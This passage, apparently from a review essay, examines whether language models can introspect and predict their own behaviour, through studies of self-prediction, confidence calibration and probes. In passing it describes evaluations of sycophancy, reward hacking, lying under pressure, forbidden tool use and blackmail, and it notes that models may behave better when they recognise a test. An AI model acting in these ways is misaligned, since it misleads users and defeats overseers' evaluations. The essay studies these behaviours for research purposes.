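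Their questions also differ from Binder and colleagues'. "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and a model can answer it correctly without consulting its own tendency to produce either sentence. Song and colleagues regard such questions as introspective because linguists treat people's answers to them as evidence of the rules those people have internalised. But a model that ignores its own probabilities here hasn't necessarily misreported anything. The experiment shows that answers about language are poor evidence of a model's own probabilities, but we can conclude less from it about how a model would respond if asked for those probabilities.

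The control for similarity is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a model's answers depend on the sentences only through its own probabilities, as they would if it read off a simulation. Then its answers should correlate with those of another model's probabilities according to

r(Meta_A, Direct_B) = r(Meta_A, Direct_A) × r(Direct_A, Direct_B).

If model A's answers correlate with its own probabilities at 0.20, and its probabilities correlate with model B's at 0.80, A's answers should correlate with B's probabilities at 0.16. This correlation rises toward 0.20 as B becomes more similar to A, with no extra jump when B is A itself. Self-simulation therefore predicts no advantage for A's own probabilities beyond what similarity explains, so failing to find one is not evidence against self-simulation.

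The correlation should fall for unrelated models in proportion to their similarity, but in the grammar experiment the average was only 0.03 lower for unrelated pairs than for a model paired with itself. After adjusting for similarity, Song and colleagues found that unrelated models did slightly better than the model itself. This suggests that the answers mostly track something all the models have learned, such as which sentence is grammatical. The small drop in correlation is better evidence than the missing advantage for the conclusion that the answers make little use of a model's own probabilities.

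Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before fine-tuning. Their disagreement is about the self-prediction advantage that appears after training. Song and colleagues suspect that it reflects differences between the models, because Binder and colleagues matched the training examples but not the models. The obvious experiment would be to train two nearly identical models to predict one of them, and see whether that model still predicts itself better than the other does.

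A tie between near-twins would still leave the predictor question partly open, because if a model simulates its own reply, a twin that behaves almost identically can simulate it too. When the target is asked to predict its reply, its only information about that reply comes from its weights and the question. A perfect twin, meaning the same model in a new conversation, would have exactly the same information in this test. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses that comparison for a different task, in which a model judges how much randomness went into a sentence. In that task, the model that has just written the sentence might have information that a new copy lacks.

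In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey reconciles the two sets of results along these lines. He thinks that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and that this advantage comes from each model's access to the abstractions it has learned. He doesn't think it shows that models are explicitly aware of how they process information. On this reading, similarity helps explain the self-prediction advantage and does not refute it.

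### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a self-prediction advantage in recent models without fine-tuning them. The π stands for the model's policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to its next words given the text so far. They define policy introspection as a model's ability to compute some property of this policy without working through the reply in words. They leave mechanistic introspection, which would also involve the model's weights or activations, to later work.

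They divide policy introspection into three kinds. In short-term introspection, a model predicts something about the next few words, and in long-term introspection, something that emerges only over a long reply. In inverse introspection, it works backwards from a reply to the prompt that probably produced it. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of the model's reply;
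- predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would favour after reasoning step by step;
- recognising which of several similar questions led to a reply the model gave;
- writing clues from which a new copy of the model has to guess a secret word.

Naphade and colleagues compared each model's predictions of itself with other models' predictions of it. Self-prediction was more accurate on average, with a p-value of 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. When predicting a word of their own reply, the models were right in 38% to 60% of cases. The researchers describe this task as covering the first ten words but report testing only the first three, so the tested words fall mostly within the range where self-simulation seems feasible. A model can also get the first word right by starting its reply, the shortcut that Binder and colleagues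 avoided by asking for a property of the reply.

The ethical dilemmas are more interesting, because here the model has to anticipate a long chain of reasoning. For GPT-5.2, Naphade and colleagues compared three sets of probabilities for the two options: those it gave after reasoning (p), those it predicted it would give (p′), and those it gave when asked for an immediate decision (p*). They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

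KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂ (p / q),

which is zero when q matches p exactly. The predictions were much closer to p than the immediate decisions were. They take this as definitive evidence that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour.

That conclusion is too strong, because the divergence heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% probability after reasoning. The divergence is 0.80 bits if its immediate decision gives A 95%, but only 0.03 bits if it gives A 50%. If the prediction prompt merely made GPT-5.2 less decisive, the model's score would improve without any insight into its future reasoning. A generic-subject control, which asks how a capable AI assistant would decide after careful thought, could help rule this out.

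### Evidence from inside the models

Naphade and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in Qwen3-32B. They used the logit lens to compare a run in which the model predicted its eventual choice with one in which it chose immediately. In the example they show, the two runs diverged at layer 60 of 64. At that layer, attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens while processing the current one, was spread over more of the text in the prediction run. Copying this attention pattern into the immediate-choice run accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the two options.

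This intervention shows that the attention pattern helps to change the answer, but not that the model consulted an estimate of its own behaviour. The prediction prompt that Naphade and colleagues print is longer than the one for an immediate choice, which by itself gives attention more text to spread over. They suggest that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model might be thinking about the dilemma more carefully, and it could do the same when predicting someone else's decision.

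In a separate experiment, Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its reply would be one of 50 arbitrary labels. Training on this behaviour alone made the model better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training. But they restricted its output to the 50 labels, so the model could succeed by giving the label it had learned to associate with the question. As with first-word prediction, success may not require separate steps for the estimate and the readout.

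The benchmark addresses one of Song and colleagues' doubts, since it finds an advantage in large models not specially trained to predict themselves. It does little to address the objection about similarity. The peer models come mostly from different developers, and Naphade and colleagues do not control for how similar two models are. They also chose tasks on which models give diverse replies, so that a correct answer could not come from widely shared knowledge. This makes similarity a bigger problem, because the less the peers resemble a model, the worse they should predict it. A model can also outpredict its peers more easily than in Binder and colleagues' version, because the peers received no training on the model they had to predict.

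### What beating an outsider proves

Other comparisons have produced mixed results, as the overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes. Binder and colleagues themselves found no advantage when a model had to predict whether it would change its answer after the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%, while guessing would have scored 50%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same claims. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to answer similar questions better, but they too doubt that the gains consistently come from privileged access.

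*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite with explanations. A model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour better than an explanation by a model from another family did, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from models seeing their own written reasoning, but it also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't write any before they answer.

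These positive and negative results differ in how much they reveal about where an error lies. If a model's predictions beat those of a capable outsider with the same examples, the asking run must contain an estimate that the outsider could not match, and some of it must have survived the readout. The strength of this inference depends on the outsider. In the published version of their paper, Binder and colleagues note that one model's failure to predict a fact doesn't prove that nobody could derive it from the data. A positive result also doesn't show how much of the estimate was lost in the readout. Llama's accuracy of 48.5% after training might be close to the best its estimate allows, or the estimate might support an accuracy of 80%.

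When a model fails to beat the outsider, it may have failed to form an estimate specific to itself, or it may have formed one and failed to report it. The information may also be in the weights but stay inactive when the model is asked. Or the behaviour may be so predictable from the examples that an outsider can learn everything the model could report. Llama's 74.5% on the "Are you sure?" questions is compatible with all of these explanations. A probe on the model's activations during the asking run could help separate them, provided it passed the text-only and other-model controls. The other-model control would need an open model, because GPT-4o's activations are not public.

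## Predicting a general tendency

Developers usually care more about a model's tendencies than about any single reply. "Would you give way to this user on this question?" is about one reply, which a model might work out by simulating it. "How often do you give way on chemistry questions?" is about a rate. If c is a type of situation, such as a chemistry question followed by an insistent objection, the rate is

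y(c) = Σ P(x | c) · P(act | x),

where the sum runs over the individual situations x of that type, P(x | c) is how large a share of them each one makes up, and P(act | x) is the probability that the model gives way in it.

The model does not need this average to behave as it does. To work out the rate when asked, it would have to think of a representative set of situations, estimate its reaction to each and average the results, all before writing the first word of its answer. Simulating one typical situation would not be enough. A model with a 40% chance of giving way on a typical chemistry question will probably stand firm, so a single simulation could suggest that it never gives way.

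A general tendency would be easier to predict from a stored summary of past behavior. Many people know they are often late because they have noticed it happening, even if they don't recall each occasion. A language model has had little opportunity to build such a summary of itself, so it may give a generic answer about AI assistants instead.

### Nine evaluations and fifteen methods

Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to tell these possibilities apart. They measured how often models did certain things in nine evaluations. Five of these use short exchanges:

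- Capability: how often the model answers exam questions correctly in each of 57 subjects.
- Sycophancy: how often it abandons a correct answer to one of these questions when the user objects.
- Reward hacking: how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns the most points.
- DiscrimEval: how much an applicant's age, sex or race changes its decisions about loans, jobs or parole.
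- MASK: how often it asserts something under pressure that it denies when asked neutrally.

In the other four, the model acts as an agent with tools. PropensityBench measures how often it uses a forbidden tool under increasing pressure. In two evaluations based on τ²-bench, it manages an airline's bookings, and the measures are how often it makes changes that the airline's policy forbids and how often it passes the customer to a human. The last uses Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, in which a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

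Each evaluation is divided into conditions, such as the exam subjects in the sycophancy test. A prediction method estimates how often the model shows the behaviour in each condition, and its score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model both without reasoning and with a small amount of it, which made twelve entries. Of the 108 combinations of entry and evaluation, they dropped nine in which the behaviour never occurred in any test condition and six in which the measurements were too noisy.

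The researchers divided the conditions of eight evaluations into a development set and a test set, and kept agentic misalignment entirely for testing. They chose the wording and settings of each method on the development data, wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, and then scored the test set once. This kept them from selecting whichever question worked best on the test data. Nine of the expected outcomes occurred, one occurred partly and three did not.

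The fifteen methods differ in what information the predictor receives and whose behaviour the question is about. The table gives each method's average correlation on the test set.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model's rate for itself (self-report) | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model's rate for capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
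| Description of the situation | The model's choice between two conflicting values | +0.09 |
| Description of the situation | The model's choice of the situation in which it is likelier to act | +0.22 |
| Description of the situation | Other models' self-reports, averaged | +0.10 |
| Measured rates in other conditions | The model's rate for itself | +0.19 |
| Measured rates in other conditions | An outside model given the same examples | +0.28 |
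| Measured rates in other conditions | An outside model given them as one block of text | +0.30 |
| Exact evaluation items | The model's predictions for itself | +0.24 |
| Exact evaluation items | The model's predictions for capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact evaluation items | Other models' predictions for themselves, averaged | +0.35 |
| Exact evaluation items | The model's choice of the item on which it is likelier to act | +0.22 |
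| New scenarios based on the description | The model's measured behaviour in them | +0.14 |
| New scenarios based on the exact items | The model's measured behaviour in them | +0.11 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, without asking any model | +0.53 |

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

A self-report based on a description had almost no relation to the model's behaviour, with a correlation of +0.04. The researchers then showed the model the exact items one at a time, asked it to predict its own outcome on each, and averaged its predictions over up to 20 items. This raised the correlation to +0.24, but half of the resulting correlations were still below 27% of their noise ceilings.

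The generic-subject control gave the model the same items but asked what capable AI agents in general would do. These answers predicted the model's own behaviour about as well as its answers about itself, at +0.28. The answers about itself were worse predictors by 0.03 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better. Other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour better still, at +0.35, although they had some advantage because averaging over several models cancels out some of their individual errors.

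A fairer comparison is to score each model's answers about itself against the behaviour of every model. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the others, a self-advantage of only 0.02. Answers based on introspection should fit the model that gave them clearly better than the others.

The comparison also answers the objection that, in the generic-subject control, a model asked about AI agents in general might simulate itself. Both questions would then draw on self-knowledge, and equal scores would prove little, but the simulated answers should still fit the model's own behaviour best. Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the questions for the six smaller models so that "you" did not appear before the final question. With these versions, asking about the model itself changed the correlation by +0.01 for descriptions (interval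 −0.06 to +0.08) and by −0.01 for items (−0.08 to +0.06).

Another of their tests looked only at whether a model can predict how it differs from other models. For each condition, they calculated two differences. The first was the model's answer about itself minus its answer about agents in general, and the second was its measured rate minus the average of the other models. If a model can predict how it differs, the two should rise and fall together. Across four versions of the questions, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and every interval included zero.

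Given a description, models answered exactly 0 in 72% of cases when asked about themselves, and in 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. Models tend to answer the first question with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and the second with an estimate of frequency. Their answers about themselves were also more flattering, but no better at showing which conditions were risky for each model.

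### How much there is to know

The best predictor, at +0.53, was the average of the other models' measured rates. It did well because models behave alike in many of the evaluations. The model-specific share, the part of the reliable variation that this average does not explain, ranged from about 0.04 for Capability to about 0.97 for forbidden airline bookings.

A failure to find self-knowledge is weak evidence against it when this share is small. With a share of 0.04 and no measurement noise, the average of other models would correlate with a model's rates at √0.96, or 0.98, so perfect self-knowledge could raise the correlation by only 0.02. Mostly the same exam subjects are hard for different models, so a model can predict its own results from which subjects are generally hard, without any self-knowledge. The same applies to reward hacking, where the share was about 0.10.

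The failure is more informative when the share is large, but the airline evaluations have other problems. Each model had only seven test conditions, so a single correlation is very uncertain. The model also saw only the opening of a long exchange whose course depended on a simulated customer, so a poor prediction might reflect how hard the conversation was to foresee.

DiscrimEval is a better test because its model-specific share was about 0.76, it had 33 test conditions, and its items contained everything the model would see when making its decision. Models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with that behaviour at +0.26, but their answers about AI agents in general predicted it equally well. DiscrimEval also provides some evidence that models' answers about themselves contain a little model-specific information. After accounting for the average of other models, these answers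 still correlated with behaviour at +0.15 (interval +0.05 to +0.26), and at +0.12 (+0.05 to +0.20) across all the evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this remaining correlation can also come from reading the items well, which would help in predicting any model.

### Giving the model its own record

A model with some private knowledge of itself should be able to predict its behaviour better than an outsider who has the same record of its past behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar gave each model its measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict its rates in the others. They gave the same record to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, and told it which model the record described. The analyst's predictions correlated with behaviour at +0.28 and the models' own at +0.19. The average difference was 0.10 (interval 0.02 to 0.19).

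Claude Sonnet 4 might be better at this kind of forecasting than some of the models it was compared with. To rule this out, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and the records of the other five. Predictions from a model's own record reached +0.24, and predictions from another model's record reached +0.25. The records were useful, but the average gain for a given model from reading its own record rather than another model's was 0.00.

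### Larger models and reasoning

Frontier models' self-reports might be more accurate, so Blandfort and Pawar compared the two groups on the four evaluations where the frontier models' behaviour varied enough. The frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, but the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a worthwhile improvement. Across the twelve entries, self-reports tended to be more accurate in models that answered more exam questions correctly (correlation 0.48), but twelve points are too few to establish this (p about 0.12).

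When shown the exact items, frontier models reached +0.36 and smaller ones +0.32. This small gain did not seem to involve self-knowledge, because the frontier models' answers matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

Reasoning could help in a way that size does not, by letting a model consider several situations and average its likely reactions. A model can hardly do this in the single step before an immediate answer. But turning on low-effort reasoning changed the self-report correlation by −0.16 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.02 for GPT-5.5 and +0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the models could see the items, reasoning improved GPT-5.5's predictions about itself by 0.06 and DeepSeek's by 0.19, but improved their predictions about AI agents in general by 0.26 and 0.28. Reasoning seems to have helped them work through the items. Blandfort and Pawar did not test higher reasoning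 settings, which would give models more room to simulate many cases.

### Is the estimate missing?

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but no model of themselves, which would make the error an inaccurate self-prediction. Two findings support this. Repeated sets of answers agreed at 0.8 to 0.95, far too closely for random errors in the readout to explain the poor results, and the answers fit all models about equally well. A faulty readout could produce this pattern only by removing what is specific to the model and keeping what is generic. Training a model to speak as a standard assistant might conceivably do that, but indirect questions designed to get around misreporting did not generally reveal hidden self-knowledge.

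The case is stronger for questions based on descriptions than for questions based on exact items. With exact items, the researchers averaged the predictions themselves, so the model never had to compute a rate, and the absence of a rate from any single run cannot explain the poor results. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model shown an item already runs it through the process that would produce its response. If so, the activations contain information about that response, and a prediction that fails to use it has a faulty readout. They think the remaining difficulty is that a model's response to the same item varies between runs.

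One of their side experiments hints at such information. They showed the six smaller models exam questions and asked each to predict how another model, identified by name, would do. The predictions correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own results (+0.28) than with those of the model it was asked about (+0.21). The predicting model's own reaction to the questions apparently influenced its prediction about the other model. This evidence is weak because it comes from the development data, and the self-advantage on exam questions in those data largely disappeared on the test set. But it illustrates how a model could have information about its own response without connecting it to a question about itself. They used only questions and answers, so they could not check whether a probe would find that information.

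The results from descriptions may also be poor because a description such as "a user objects to a correct chemistry answer" fits many situations that the benchmark does not include. When Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from the descriptions and measured the models' behaviour in them, the measured rates predicted the benchmark rates at only +0.14. So even a model that knew exactly how it behaves in the kind of situation described might score poorly. If this were the main problem, self-reports should match behaviour in the new scenarios better than behaviour in the benchmark. They did on DiscrimEval (+0.53 against +0.35), but not on sycophancy, reward hacking or forbidden airline bookings.

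Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. A model could then describe its ordinary behaviour correctly and still be wrong about its behaviour in the evaluation, and none of the controls would detect this. Recognising the test might also explain why some frontier models never misbehaved in the agentic evaluations. These floor effects removed some correct self-reports from the analysis, because a correlation is undefined when the rate is always zero. GPT-5.5, for example, denied that it would use forbidden tools in PropensityBench, and it never used them. But every other model made the same denial, including those that went on to use the tools, so GPT-5.5's correct answer is not evidence of self-knowledge.

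### Stated preferences and actual choices

Some studies find that what models say predicts what they do. Many of them compare stated preferences, which a model expresses when asked, with revealed preferences, which researchers infer from its choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between the values models endorse and the choices they make in context. They also argue that the usual method of forcing a model to choose between two options distorts the measurement. A model with no preference must still pick one, and the researcher records that choice as a preference.

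In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a strong link between models' preferences and their advice. They asked five frontier models which they preferred in every pairing of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. Rankings built from the two sets of answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

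The link weakened when the task was less like the original question. Slama and colleagues asked the models to answer reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a given recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. On complex agentic tasks, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

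"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. Both are about the same two recipients, and a model can answer both from one judgment of their merits. The model doesn't have to predict its own behaviour, because the researchers make the prediction by assuming that its advice will follow the same judgment. The advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues admit may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. If all the models prefer the same recipients, one model's ranking might predict another's advice as accurately as its own. Blandfort and Pawar point out that studies of this kind don't make this comparison.

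Consistent preferences are not enough to predict behaviour in other settings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a ranking fitted to each model's choices in each of four subject areas correctly predicted, on average, 94% of its other choices in that area, but the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard psychological and economic tests with those estimated from strategic games. One of the estimated preference weights was high for every model in the tests but substantially lower in the games, so the test results did not carry over directly to the games.

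### Intentions stated in the same conversation

A self-report can also influence the behaviour it is supposed to predict. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questionnaires based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory in which people's actions follow from their intentions. The questions were specific, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, whereas correlations for broad personality traits rarely exceed 0.20.

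The models then did four tasks, either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a separate one. They played a card game that measured risk-taking, answered moral dilemmas before and after hearing a conflicting opinion, rated their confidence in factual answers, and took a test of implicit bias. The first two columns of figures show how well stated intentions (or, for honesty, stated attitudes) predicted behaviour. The last column shows how closely behaviour in the same conversation matched behaviour in a separate one.

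| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour in the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation between the models' stated intentions and their behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. Their stated intentions stayed fairly similar in the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour did not. When the questionnaire is in the same conversation, the model processes its earlier answers as it acts, so they can affect its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the agreement in the same conversation came from this influence, not from a lasting tendency that the model had reported.

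The specificity of the questions mattered too. Questionnaires about the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists use most, hardly predicted behaviour on the first three tasks even in the same conversation, with correlations of at most 0.07. But specific questions did not guarantee accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar asked about particular behaviours in particular situations, in separate conversations, and found almost no relation between the answers and behaviour. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate.

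Llama-3.3-70B is also the model that predicted, in Blandfort and Pawar's study, that it would never give way to an insistent user. The two results are compatible because Blandfort and Pawar compared a model's rates across situations, while Kocielnik and colleagues correlated its answers with its behaviour across random seeds, system prompts and other settings. Kocielnik and colleagues used two questionnaires, worded in favour of opposite policies, and reversed the sign of the behavioural score to match the policy. Part of a correlation may therefore come from a model's answers favouring one policy more than the other while its behaviour stays the same. This makes their positive results weak evidence that a model can predict where its own behaviour will vary.

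### Tendencies added by fine-tuning

The best evidence that models can describe their general tendencies comes from experiments in which researchers first train a tendency into them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked how they decide between two lotteries, the models called themselves risk-seeking, although their training included no self-descriptions. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices alone, and the models then gave accurate numerical reports of how heavily they weighed different attributes. However, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable without further training, and in a similar experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, the models' reports at first lagged far behind their choices.

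The way fine-tuning changes a model may explain why it can report these tendencies. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible kind, was enough to produce such self-descriptions, and that adding a single fixed direction to the activations reproduced the full effect. A direction that is added in every run is also present when someone asks the model about itself. The cause of the tendency is then already among the model's activations, so the model doesn't have to simulate a range of situations or average over them.

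The question is also easier because "risk-seeking" describes only which way a model leans overall, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for separate rates in many conditions. A model might even give the right word only because the added direction makes it more likely to talk about risk in any context. Asking the fine-tuned model about AI agents in general would test this. If it also describes them as risk-seeking, its answer about itself is poor evidence of self-knowledge.

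Reports become less accurate when the trained behaviour depends on a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning with an adapter acts much like adding a constant direction, but self-awareness declines when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger. If the question doesn't contain the trigger, the information behind the behaviour may stay inactive while the model answers. Many ordinary tendencies may be more like this than like a general taste for risk. A model that gives way on chemistry questions but not on history questions is responding to features of each exchange, and a one-sentence description of the situation may reproduce few of them.

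## Internal predictions that are missing from the answer

The studies of general tendencies gave little sign that models had a better estimate than the one they reported. For the length of a model's reply and the likelihood that its answer is correct, however, researchers have extracted better predictions from the model's computations than the model gives in words.

### The length of the coming reply

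Dong and colleagues studied four chat models with seven or eight billion weights and the four base models they were built from, which were trained only to continue text. They recorded each model's activations at the end of a prompt, then had the model write its reply with no randomness. They trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the reply's length in tokens from those activations. On new prompts, the probe's predictions correlated strongly with the true lengths for the chat models and more weakly for the base models. Other probes predicted the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal that would appear in a story, and whether the answer to a hard question would be correct.

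They then told the chat models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before giving it. The base models received worked examples with the lengths filled in. The rank correlation between estimated and actual length was close to zero for the base models and only slightly better for most of the chat models.

This gap does not yet show a faulty readout, because the probe read the run that produced the reply, while the estimates came from a second run. The prompt in the second run also included the request for an estimate, which might have kept the length information from forming and may also have changed the reply. Dong and colleagues compared each estimate with the reply from the first run, so if the request changed the reply's length, a model that correctly predicted the new length would have scored badly.

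Some of the probe's success may come from the wording of the prompts, since a request for a definition usually gets a shorter reply than a request for an essay. But this makes the models' own estimates look worse, because guessing from the wording would also have produced a positive correlation. At the least, the models failed to use information that was in the prompt.

The probes found length information mainly in the middle layers, and it partly faded in the last ones. This makes sense in the acting run, where the last layers only have to produce the next token. If that token is "The", they don't need to keep the length of the whole reply in a form the model could output as a number.

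### Confidence in an answer

A model's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. It is the best-studied self-prediction, partly because researchers can check it against an answer key. Confidence also makes it easier to avoid the problem of separate runs. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so if a researcher asks about confidence right after the answer, in the same conversation, the run that reports confidence also contains the activations that produced the answer.

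Researchers compare the confidence a model states with the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer, or with the output of a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They usually score each signal by how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones (the AUC, where 0.5 is chance).

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57% right but stated near-maximum confidence for almost 98% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the spread of its probabilities for the first token of the answer. Probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token they read, and the best one read a middle layer at the last token of the answer.

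In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images. For each of 100 photographs, the models chose the name of the dish from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test with the photographs degraded in 18 ways, including blurring, compression and darkening. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The other, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence figure in only one of five trial attempts and usually just named the dish.

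Kumaran (2026) made a larger comparison in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, testing four models without reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUC for stated confidence and for token probabilities in the three studies.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia (Cacioli) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
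| Qwen2-VL-2B, clear photographs (Ferdous) | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, strong glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Four larger models, multiple choice (Kumaran) | 0.29–0.65 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 |

The most striking gap in the table rests on a single mistake by Qwen2-VL-2B, which had an accuracy of 0.99 on 100 clear photographs. Its AUC of 0.92 only means that this wrong answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the right ones. The result under strong glare, where the model made 13 mistakes, is better evidence. In severe low light the model made 78 mistakes, and token probabilities detected them no better than stated confidence did. Accuracy fell by 0.77, while average token probability fell by only 0.06 and average stated confidence by 0.03, so the internal estimate itself was poor in this condition, whatever the readout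 lost in the others.

Token probabilities are also a less useful standard for models that reason before they answer. In Kumaran's tests of such models, stated confidence detected errors better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. A reasoning model's final answer usually follows from the reasoning it has already written, so the answer's tokens can have probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning was doubtful.

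The gap also appears in wording, not just in numbers. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared how decisively models worded their answers with an internal measure of their confidence. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the two matched about as poorly as they would by chance, or worse. Instructions helped somewhat, but no one wording worked best for every model.

### Why a well-calibrated model can still be uninformative

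Many studies measure confidence by its calibration error, and this can hide the gap completely. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and states 70% every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence says nothing about which answers are wrong, and its AUC is 0.5.

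The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), combines both properties. If all answers in a group have the same confidence, it divides exactly into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (n_b / N)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − Σ (n_b / N)(accuracy_b − a)² + a(1 − a),

where a is the overall accuracy. The first sum measures miscalibration. The second is the resolution, which is large when the groups differ in accuracy, and the last term depends only on how hard the questions are for the model.

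*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for an internal signal and 0.043 for a measure of consensus in the model's behaviour. The differences were within the margin of error, and the three figures came from partly different questions. However, the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, so a study that reported only calibration error would not have detected that anything was missing from what the models said.

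### Where the information might get lost

If a model's activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than its words do, some of the information in the activations isn't reaching its words. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose that models encode accuracy and stated confidence in unrelated directions. They trained one probe on runs in which a model only answered questions, and another on runs in which it only said how confident it was that it could answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's estimate correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts. The second probe predicted stated confidence even better. But the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions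 at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its own accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

Right angles are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two arbitrary directions are almost always close to right angles. Probes at right angles can also give the same answers. If w₁ and w₂ are the directions and Σ describes how the activations vary together (their covariance), the correlation between the probes' outputs is

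w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

which equals the cosine similarity only if the activations vary independently and by equal amounts. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together. A probe that reads one and a probe that reads the other point at right angles, but their outputs correlate perfectly. The two probes also come from different runs. The accuracy probe shows that the information is there when the model answers, which leaves open whether it is there when the model rates its confidence.

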